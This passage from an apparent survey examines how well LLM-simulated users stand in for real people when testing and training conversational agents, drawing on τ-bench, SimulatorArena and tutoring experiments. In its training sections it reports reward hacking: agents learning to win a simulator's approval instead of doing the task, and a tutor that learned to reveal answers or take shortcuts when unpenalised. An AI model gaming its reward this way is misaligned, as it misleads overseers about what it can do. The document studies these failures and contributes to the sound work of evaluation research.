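Zhou, Sun and colleagues summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- **Communication style:** how long, polite and varied the messages are.
- **Information:** how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often she sounds unsure, asks questions or objects.
- **Reaction to errors:** how often she shows emotion, accuses the agent or changes her plan.
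- **Outcomes:** 100 × (1 − ECE), where ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, over five bands of task difficulty.
- **Ratings:** 100 × (1 − the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's), with every answer scaled from 0 to 1.

The first four scores are averages over several behaviours. If a behaviour has the value H for people and M for the simulator, its score is

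100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 6.7 on short messages, where the rates are 29.0% and 1.0%. When a behaviour is rare, the formula can give a low score for a small difference. In a test on 50 of the tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and a simulator in 0.0%, which gives a score of 0 for a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

The table shows three of the simulators. The column for people compares each group of participants with the others.

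| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

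DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest, yet it matched people's success rates as closely as another group of people did. A tester who only wanted a success rate would do better to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The index doesn't reflect this because all but two simulators scored between 80 and 92 on outcomes, so outcome scores hardly affect the ranking.

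Asking for more realistic behaviour did not help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On the 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt for one model, but it fits the earlier finding that models overdo instructions about manner.

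Similar problems appear outside customer service. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas of chatbot use, and concluded that simulation may make chatbots look better than they are.

### Success rates depend on who plays the user

Changing the simulator can affect an agent's score more than improving the agent would. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks in *τ-bench* and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs that varied by about 3 points, so the nearly 9-point difference is probably real, although Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training.

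They then gave 18 of these tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To select the tasks, they had run each one five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then taken three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%.

The success rate with the American participants was 45.2%, close to the simulated rate, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. People succeeded in 30.8% of their attempts at tasks that had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of their attempts at tasks that had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points.

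Some of that miscalibration comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time in simulation will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. If Seshadri and colleagues had repeated the five simulated runs, the agent would probably have succeeded at some of the "impossible" tasks and failed some of the "certain" ones, even with no people involved. Zhou, Sun and colleagues largely avoid this problem by defining a task's difficulty as the average over all their simulators.

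Among the Americans, the agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), at 39.4%, than with white speakers of Standard American English, at 50.6%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

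The simulator was a worse stand-in for AAVE speakers, with an ECE of 20.3 compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. This follows almost directly from the difference in success. Both groups were compared with the same simulated customers, whose average success rate of 50% is further from the AAVE speakers' 39.4% than from the Standard American English speakers' 50.6%. The simulation hides this difference between the groups, which a developer would discover only by testing with both.

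The ECE figures for single countries are less reliable because each group had about 40 people doing four tasks each, or roughly 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. With samples that small, even a perfect simulator would have an ECE of around 7 points by chance. The ECE was 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants, so some of the difference could be noise.

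Seshadri and colleagues also tried two changes to the simulator's prompt, and a developer couldn't have predicted from the prompt which groups would benefit. When they told the simulator to use polite words sparingly, the ECE improved for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians. When they gave it a name and city from each country, the ECE improved by 7.9 points for India, worsened by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

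### When a ranking survives

Neither of these comparisons shows whether simulators rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each. A ranking can be right even if every success rate is too high, but it can change if the simulator removes a difficulty that some agents handle better than others. For example, if many real users write terse messages and the simulated users never do, an agent that handles terse messages poorly could rank higher in simulation than it would with people.

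| | Success with clear messages | Success with terse messages | Success with real users | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Agent B | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

Agent B is better for real users, but simulation favours agent A by 10 points.

*SimulatorArena* provides the best-known evidence that rankings of assistants carry over from simulated users to people. It contains 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on a mathematics problem or a document such as an email or a blog post. The people rated each assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had one copy of GPT-4o play each user and a second copy rate the new conversations. They grouped the ratings by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, which gave 27 averages for each task, and correlated the simulated averages with the human ones.

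With a simple prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt included a profile of the user, taken from her real conversation. For tutoring, the best profile described only how she interacted, such as how long her messages were and how she gave feedback. For documents, it also included her background, preferences and writing style. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

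Some of the remaining error comes from the rating model. When it read the real conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with people's for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. With simulated users instead of real ones, the correlation fell slightly for tutoring, to 0.77, and more for documents, to 0.70.

These figures should be read with caution because some of the nine assistants were much weaker than the rest. In the document task, people gave similar ratings to all of them except the two small Phi-3 models, so a simulator could get a good correlation mainly by giving those two low ratings. A developer usually wants to compare two good versions of the same agent, which is harder.

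The second reason is that a profile may describe a user as critical when she complained a lot because her assistant was poor. The simulated user will then criticize that assistant because of the profile rather than the assistant's performance. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues include this fault among the ten they planted in simulators, though nobody has measured how much it affects *SimulatorArena*. A profile taken from the user's conversation with a different assistant would avoid this fault.

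The researchers then ranked 18 assistants using only simulated users. In tutoring, the simulated users solved 48% of the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% with the much weaker Phi-3 Medium. Without human conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, we can't tell whether real students would have had the same trouble. The human participants were also adults who chose their own competition math problems from a collection, so the results are weak evidence of how a simulator would rank tutors for ten-year-olds.

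Other studies also find that simulated users can rank systems correctly overall while getting much else wrong. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. GPT-4o also played a simulated twin of each person, based on a profile the person had filled in two years earlier. People preferred the two versions fine-tuned on human preferences, and the twins recovered the overall order. But the twins predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own earlier or repeated judgements did. The twins also discussed different topics than people did and were more strongly influenced by where a reply appeared on the screen.

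*AutoSim* (2026) compares a simulated user's ranking of 12 search systems with the official ranking by NIST, the US standards institute. The two rankings put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order, which corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.66. The 95% interval for τ is wide, from 0.30 to 0.90, because there are so few systems. When the researchers added two more systems, the simulator ranked one of them 10th of 14, while NIST had ranked it third. This level of average agreement is useful for narrowing down a long list, but it doesn't settle which of two particular systems is better.

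How lifelike simulated users are is only loosely related to how accurately they rank systems. *SimEval-IR* (2026) measures both realism and ranking accuracy for simulated search users. Simulators whose clicks went about as far down the results as real users' clicks tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of about 0.4 in magnitude. How well a trained classifier could tell simulators from real users had almost no relation to ranking accuracy (0.09).

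Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also found that the *SimulatorArena* simulator agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, while their own simulator was more faithful to users. When they told a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes, the agents' scores and ranking changed, but none of the earlier evaluation methods they tested detected it.

### Does the user notice a worse agent?

A simulator can rank agents only if it responds differently to good and bad ones. To test this in *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built a helpful shopping assistant and a bad one that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched a poorly indexed catalogue. They randomly assigned 897 people's shopping tasks to the two assistants, about 80% of them to the helpful one, and collected 4,146 conversations. People reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the helpful one (0.16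 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) then built simulators that had not been exposed to the bad assistant. One was a Gemini model fine-tuned on conversations with the good assistant, and another received three similar conversations as examples before each message. When these simulators talked to the bad assistant, they showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as real people did. A third simulator, which had only a prompt, stayed polite and patient, even though the prompt told it to leave if it became too annoyed.

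This is a good test because a developer always wants to try an agent that didn't exist when the simulator's training data was collected. It doesn't require the simulated users to be convincing in other ways. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations gave all the simulators an average score of 0.004 for likeness to people, where 1 means certainly human. Even a classifier that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

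But the two assistants in *ConvApparel* were very different, and a simulator that responds to sabotage may not respond to a small improvement. A language model judged the simulated users' frustration, and when it judged real people's conversations, it tended to exaggerate the difference between the assistants.

### Which failures appear

Developers often read failed conversations to decide what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who caused each failure.

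| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People misunderstood the task or did only part of it more often than simulated customers did. Failures that the customer caused can still be useful to a developer, because the agent could have prevented some of them by asking a better question. The agent gave wrong information or left some out in 31.4% of the simulated conversations, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% of those with people, depending on the group. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of the simulated conversations, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% of those with people. A developer relying on the simulated conversations would spend too much time on what the agent says and too little on actions it should not have taken.

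The most serious mismatch between simulated users and people comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions that might be responsible. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest could use whatever they normally would. The chatbot users chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the others, and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the others.

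When a language model played the patient, it chose the right action 57.3% of the time, about as often as the chatbots did on their own (56.3%). It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and medical problem, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. People did roughly 20 to 33 points better on the problems that simulated patients got right, so the simulation gave some indication of which problems were harder. However, the margins of error were about as large as this difference. Simulated and human results for naming conditions were unrelated.

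Transcripts of real conversations show failures that these simulated patients could hardly reproduce. Bean and colleagues examined 30 transcripts, and in 16 the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. A developer who tested only with the simulated patients would conclude that the chatbot needed more medical knowledge, when the larger problem was communication between the person and the chatbot.

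Simulated users also plan their requests differently from people. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, on tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift. People usually worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. An assistant that loses track of a plan over a series of small requests could therefore look reliable in simulation. People and simulated users also differed in how much they relied on earlier messages, what feedback they gave and how aware they were of the assistant's false statements.

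Wang and colleagues found that the conversations were about equally useful to simulated users and to people. However, GPT-4o judged the usefulness in both cases, and the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's models, while people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that simulated users would report the same usefulness as people.

### Whether people would be satisfied

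Simulated users tend to rate agents more generously than people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked whether the agent felt human-like, with the options no, partially and yes. GPT-5.1's average answer was 1.11 steps higher than people's, out of a possible two. Its average rating for willingness to use the agent again was also 0.83 steps higher, on a five-option scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

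On the index, most simulators score about 74 for agreement with people's ratings, while people score 97.4 for agreement with each other. The 97.4 seems too high, because in *SimulatorArena* two people who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant gave it different ratings 85% of the time, and their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten 56% of the time. The 97.4 may come from comparing the averages of whole groups, in which case the gap between simulators and people is smaller than it looks.

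Replacing the simulated user's rating with an outside judge's doesn't solve the problem. The people in *ConvApparel* reported how they had felt at each point in their conversations. A language model that read the same conversations agreed only weakly with their reported satisfaction (Kendall's τ of 0.165), and human readers did no better (0.155). But the model and the human readers agreed fairly well with each other (0.579). A developer who validates a judge against human readers, which is the usual practice, may find good agreement and still not know whether the user was satisfied.

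Averaging over many conversations cancels out individual moods, which is probably why GPT-4o's ratings of real conversations in *SimulatorArena* matched people's so well once the researchers had grouped them. A judge's ratings can therefore be useful for comparing assistants even when they don't show whether a particular user was happy.

The automatic score in *τ-bench* often differs from people's judgment of whether a conversation succeeded, so a success rate on this benchmark doesn't measure the share of customers who would leave satisfied. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be errors by people, since a customer can't see that the agent has changed the wrong order in the database, and others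 may come from known errors in the benchmark's tasks.

### A procedure for testing

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. In practice, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which claim the test has to support. A claim that version B is better than version A requires people to talk to both versions, not only to the winner.
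2. Run every agent several times with at least three simulators that behave differently, such as two prompted models from different companies and one trained on real users' messages. Report the result for each simulator as well as the average.
3. Select a subset of tasks for people that covers every subject area, easy and hard tasks, and the tasks on which the simulators disagreed. Work out the difficulty of a task from different runs than those used in the comparison.
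4. Recruit people who resemble the agent's real users, including groups whose language or experience differs, and randomly assign them to agents without saying which is which.
5. Report behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately, and take the ratings from the people who had the conversations.
6. Read the failures from both sets of conversations and list those that occurred only with people.

The second step protects against the quirks of one model, but not against faults that the models share. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines this problem in simulated populations. Nearly every simulator in the comparisons above was too polite and too forthcoming, so three of them could easily agree on a success rate that is 10 points too high. Running several is at least affordable. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 100 usable conversations cost $0.11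 with its small fine-tuned simulator and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the small one trails real conversations by 28.2% on naturalness.

Testing with people costs much more than testing with simulated users. A tester needs about 350 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. At *SimulatorArena*'s price for a tutoring conversation, testing two agents would cost about $3,700. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many, so a small team may only be able to confirm large improvements.

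A tester can also use the human check to correct the simulated success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 1,000 tasks in simulation. On the 200 tasks that people repeated, it succeeds 76% of the time in simulation and 62% with people. Subtracting the 14-point gap from 78% gives an estimated success rate with people of 64% across all 1,000 tasks.

This estimate is more precise than the plain 62% only if the simulator tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks as people. If the two sets of results vary about equally, their task-by-task correlation must be above 0.5. The simulated patients' results on naming conditions were unrelated to people's, so the correction would only add noise there, and the tester should report the human figure alone.

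## Training an agent against simulated users: how realism limits what it learns

An unrealistic simulated user produces a wrong score in a test, but in training it affects what the agent learns. The agent practises only what the simulated user's replies call for, so if users state every detail at the start, it never learns to ask for missing ones. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a training method that addresses this by rewriting precise requests as vague ones. An agent trained on them learned to ask clarifying questions only when it needed to.

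### How replies become habits

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the agent holds several conversations from the same starting point, say eight, and each earns a reward. The algorithm makes the agent's words in a conversation more likely if the reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. It does not train on the user's words, because the agent did not choose them.

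The agent learns only from differences in reward within a group of conversations. Suppose a tutor holds eight conversations with the pupil who cannot borrow. In four of them it works out that she took 1/3 from 2/3 and asks her about it, and in the other four it just says "try again". If she corrects herself only when the tutor finds her mistake, the four conversations with a diagnosis earn 1, the others earn 0, and the algorithm makes diagnosis more likely. If she "understands" after any hint, all eight conversations earn 1 and the tutor gains nothing by diagnosing her mistake. Any small difference in reward then decides what it learns, so a judge that scores short lessons slightly higher would teach it to say "try again" every time.

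The strongest simulated pupils that Do and colleagues tested corrected themselves almost as often after generic hints as after targeted ones, so a tutor practising with them would gain very little from diagnosing their mistakes correctly.

An agent can also learn to exploit the simulator's quirks. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that many simulators agree with the agent's errors, and that RL can then teach the agent to win the simulator's approval instead of doing the task. A simulated pupil that says "I see now" after any confident explanation rewards wrong explanations as much as right ones.

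### One agent, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested whether the simulator's realism matters to the people who later use the agent. They trained the same small agent, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, separately against four simulated users, keeping the judges, grading instructions and algorithm the same. Each run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and 600 GPU hours.

All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model and received a short summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted. The simplest used a plain role-play prompt. Another used the real user's first message and role-played the rest. A third added a randomly chosen persona, such as someone in a hurry or someone who types carelessly. The fine-tuned simulator also began with the real first message, but it had learned from about 269,000 WildChat conversations how to write the later ones.

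The researchers used the same user persona for every conversation in a GRPO group. Otherwise, a conversation with a hurried user might get a lower reward than one with a patient user, and the algorithm would attribute the difference to the agent's words.

They first compared the agents on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. In each task, the agent reads a conversation so far and writes the next reply, and three language models check the reply against a list of requirements. In the table, an agent wins a task if its reply meets more requirements than the other agent's, and a tie counts as half a win.

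| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play after a real first message, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Then 283 people blindly compared three agents: the untrained one, the one trained with plain role-play and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The researchers randomly assigned each person a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing, and let them choose a topic from a list. Participants saw two agents' replies side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns.

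Training with plain role-play raised the judges' score for the agent from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the simulated user it trained with. But people preferred this agent to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable benefit for them. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained agent and 57.3% of its comparisons with the agent trained with role-play.

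These figures may not generalise far. The agent had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model might gain less from a better simulator or be better at exploiting a poor one. The human comparison covered only writing, which probably favours the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, training with that simulator instead of plain role-play gave an advantage of 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but the differences in mathematics and coding were not statistically significant. The human comparison also left out the agent trained with personas, which did better on WildBench than the one trained with plain role-play.

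Suh and colleagues also appear to have trained each agent only once. The intervals reflect variation between participants but not between training runs. When the researchers repeated the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, the simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench, so the order is probably not due to chance.

### Personas and larger simulators

The personas contributed less than they appear to in the table. The agent trained with them won 51.0% (±2.8 percentage points) of its comparisons with the agent whose simulator had the real first message but no personas, so most of the improvement over plain role-play came from the real first message. The persona-trained agent won only 41.5% of its comparisons with the agent trained on the fine-tuned simulator.

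Using a larger model to role-play the user also helped little. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona simulator with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting agents met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the agents met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. They conclude that size helps only when the simulator has learned from real users. They suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better.

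The contrast is less sharp than that conclusion implies. Among the newer role-playing models, the agent trained with the larger one beat the agent trained with the smaller one 53.3% of the time (± 2.7 percentage points), so a small gain is likely. Among the fine-tuned simulators, increasing the size from 14 to 32 billion parameters brought a clear gain, but increasing it from 7 to 14 billion did not.

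### Meeting an unfamiliar user

Testing the trained agent with simulators it did not train with is a cheaper check than a human study. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100. The rows differ in difficulty, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The second fine-tuned simulator learned from a different set of WildChat conversations, most of them with newer OpenAI models.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained agent | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
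|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The trained agents look equally good when tested with plain role-play. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of role-played user would therefore have no warning that people would find no improvement. Differences between the agents appear only when the simulated users are harder to talk to. As conversations got longer, the agent trained with role-play after a real first message also fell further behind the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator when the fine-tuned simulator was used for testing, but the gap stayed about the same when the role-playing simulator was used.

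These tests agree with the human study about which agent is better, although the human study covers only one of the three role-play simulators. The tests may favour the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator, because both fine-tuned test simulators imitate WildChat users. The judges also supplied the reward in training, so an agent that had learned to produce what they score highly would keep that advantage whichever simulator played the user.

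Suh and colleagues also trained an agent without any simulated user. This agent wrote only the next reply in a real conversation, and the same judges graded it. On WildBench it beat the persona-trained agent 57.9% of the time and was about even with the agent trained against the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3%. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. In whole simulated conversations, the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the agent trained without one. Human raters did not compare these two agents.

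Even so, this result matters to anyone planning to train an agent with role-played users. On WildBench, simulating whole conversations took more resources than training on old transcripts and produced a worse agent.

### Why a lifelike chatter can make a poor customer

Suh and colleagues took the recipe for their fine-tuned simulator from UserLM-8b, an earlier model that learned to write users' messages from WildChat. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that specially trained simulators were less like people on *τ-bench* than the best prompted models. This is because a simulator has to do two things on *τ-bench*, and chat data trains it for only one of them.

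The fine-tuned simulator learned to continue a conversation from a brief summary of the user's goal. A *τ-bench* customer has to follow much longer instructions, which in Mei Davis's case include asking how much money each of her two options would save. A simulator could write a lifelike "hi, need to return something" and then never ask for the amounts. The agent would then earn 0 for a conversation it had handled properly, and the training algorithm would make its good replies less likely.

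Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tried to meet both demands with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. They trained the models on human conversations, then on a dataset in which people explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. Finally, they used RL on a wide range of simulation tasks, including customer-service conversations in which the simulator had to show one of 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. The reward was higher if the behaviour came at a natural moment and fitted the facts of the case, and lower if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of acting it out.

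Phan and colleagues report that on *τ-bench*, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time with three leading commercial models playing the user. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real people. The comparison may be flawed, because 63.6% is exactly the rate that Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the 20-point gap comes from the stronger agent, and the simulators that match 63.6% make the task too hard.

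They then trained one agent on interactive tasks with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. They tested both on eight kinds of task, three of them new, with nine simulated users that neither agent had met in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points, and averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the other agent.

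The main results include no score for the untrained agent, so it isn't clear whether training against GPT-5.5 helped. They also include no tests with real people. Simulators from different companies share many faults, so results from nine of them are much weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations, although the four models built to simulate people make the group more varied.

Phan and colleagues also used the simulator's private reasoning to give the agent more detailed feedback than a single reward. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the agent's reply and what the simulated user privately thought of it and said next, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. For a tutor that said "try again", the note might be that the pupil did not know which step was wrong.

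The algorithm then calculates how likely each word of the agent's reply would have been if the agent had seen the note. Let Δ be the logarithm of that probability minus the logarithm of the probability without the note. The word receives the weight

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

and training makes words with higher weights more likely. With β = 1, a word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.67, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.33. This raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09. But a language model invents the private thoughts. If a simulated pupil "understands" a useless hint, her thoughts will praise it too, and the coach will pass the praise on to the tutor.

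### Tutors trained with a model as the student

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor model entirely in simulated lessons, with Llama 3.1 8B as the student in every lesson. They chose 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. The student began half of the lessons with an attempt, and the tutor began the other half.

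After each lesson, the student answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is *r*, a number between 0 and 1. Judges also read the lesson and check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. If any of them rejects the lesson, the algorithm subtracts a penalty λ:

reward = *r* if every judge accepts the lesson, and *r* − λ otherwise

With λ = 0.75, a lesson that reveals the answer earns 0.25 if the student always answers correctly afterward, the same as a lesson that reveals nothing and after which the student is correct a quarter of the time. The table shows the results on 500 new problems, where a different model judged whether the tutor revealed the solution.

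| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Lessons that revealed the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

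Without a penalty for revealing answers, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer in nine lessons out of ten. The reward is more at fault than the simulator, because a real child can also write down an answer they have just heard. With small penalties, the tutor still found shortcuts, such as asking the student to work out "2 + 3 = ?" when that was the last step. It revealed more solutions at a penalty of λ = 1 (18.4%) than at λ = 0.75, which suggests that results vary between training runs.

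This student doesn't have to hide knowledge, as other simulated learners may have to, because it often can't solve these problems. But a small language model may struggle for different reasons than a child does, so a hint that helps one may not help the other. The model also retains nothing from the lesson, which affects its answers only while the text is in its context.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test of learning would come later and use different problems. They also say that a single student model may not reflect the diversity of real learners, and that nobody has tested the tutor with real students.

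### The chess tutor

*StudentSim*, the source of the simulators and their scores, also reports an experiment that uses a simulated student only to train a chess tutor. People judged the results. Each training example begins with a real player's bad move. The tutor writes guidance, the simulated student reads it and chooses a new move, and the tutor's reward depends on how much better the new move is according to Stockfish, a strong chess program.

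The researchers compared three tutors built from the same model. One had no RL, and the other two were trained by RL, one with a GPT-5.4 student and one with StudentSim. They used the version of StudentSim trained on many players together, not the simulators of individual players. Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' explanations without knowing which tutor had written them. Accuracy is the share of explanations with no misleading factual error, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5.

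| Tutor | Accuracy | Quality of guidance | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| RL with a GPT-5.4 student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| RL with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The means come from 74 annotations, so the accuracy figures correspond to 56, 53 and 67 explanations without a misleading error. The three-explanation difference between no RL and the GPT-5.4 student could easily be chance. The StudentSim tutor's lead is probably not chance, although several players rated some of the same explanations, so the 74 annotations are not all independent.

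The more important problem is that the StudentSim tutor's reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 tutor's reward lacked. One scored whether the explanation followed the intended teaching style. The other reduced the reward when the explanation misdescribed the board, for example by naming the wrong square. Both multiplied the reward for the better move, so a good move could not make up for a bad score on either.

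These extra parts of the reward closely match two of the three ratings. A tutor that loses reward for misdescribing the board should make fewer factual errors, whoever plays the student. The players rated personalisation for a student who prefers leading questions, and the style score also rewards a chosen way of teaching. StudentSim led the GPT-5.4 tutor by only 0.23 points on quality of guidance, the rating least directly tied to the extra parts.

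*StudentSim* argues that the simulator still deserves credit for the result of the comparison, because both parts read the simulator's internal representations, which a commercial model like GPT-5.4 does not expose. The researchers therefore could not attach the same parts to GPT-5.4, but they could have run StudentSim without them. A developer could also have added similar checks to any reward, because the board position is known and an ordinary program can verify whether a knight is on the square the tutor mentions.

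The style score may also have been necessary because a reward based only on the next move favours telling over asking. The GPT-5.4 student found the best move 97% of the time when guidance explained the correction directly, compared with 52% when the tutor asked leading questions. For StudentSim the figures were 99.6% and 76%. The reward therefore favours telling more strongly with GPT-5.4, which could be why the GPT-5.4 tutor scored lower on personalisation than the tutor with no RL.

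The players judged explanations, and nobody measured whether chess learners improved after reading them.

None of these experiments shows whether a simulated student that stays at its assigned ability level trains a better tutor than one that doesn't. Testing this would require varying only how ability is controlled, then measuring what real students learn. Each part of such an experiment is uncommon. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 papers on tutoring with language models, published up to August 2026. Fifteen trained a tutor for teaching, 14 used simulated students, 10 measured human learning, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

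In a five-month trial in a high school, RL chose each student's next practice problem. These students did better in an unassisted final exam than those who followed a fixed sequence. The result is encouraging for RL in teaching, but the trial compared orders of practice and did not evaluate simulated students.

### Realistic users or varied ones

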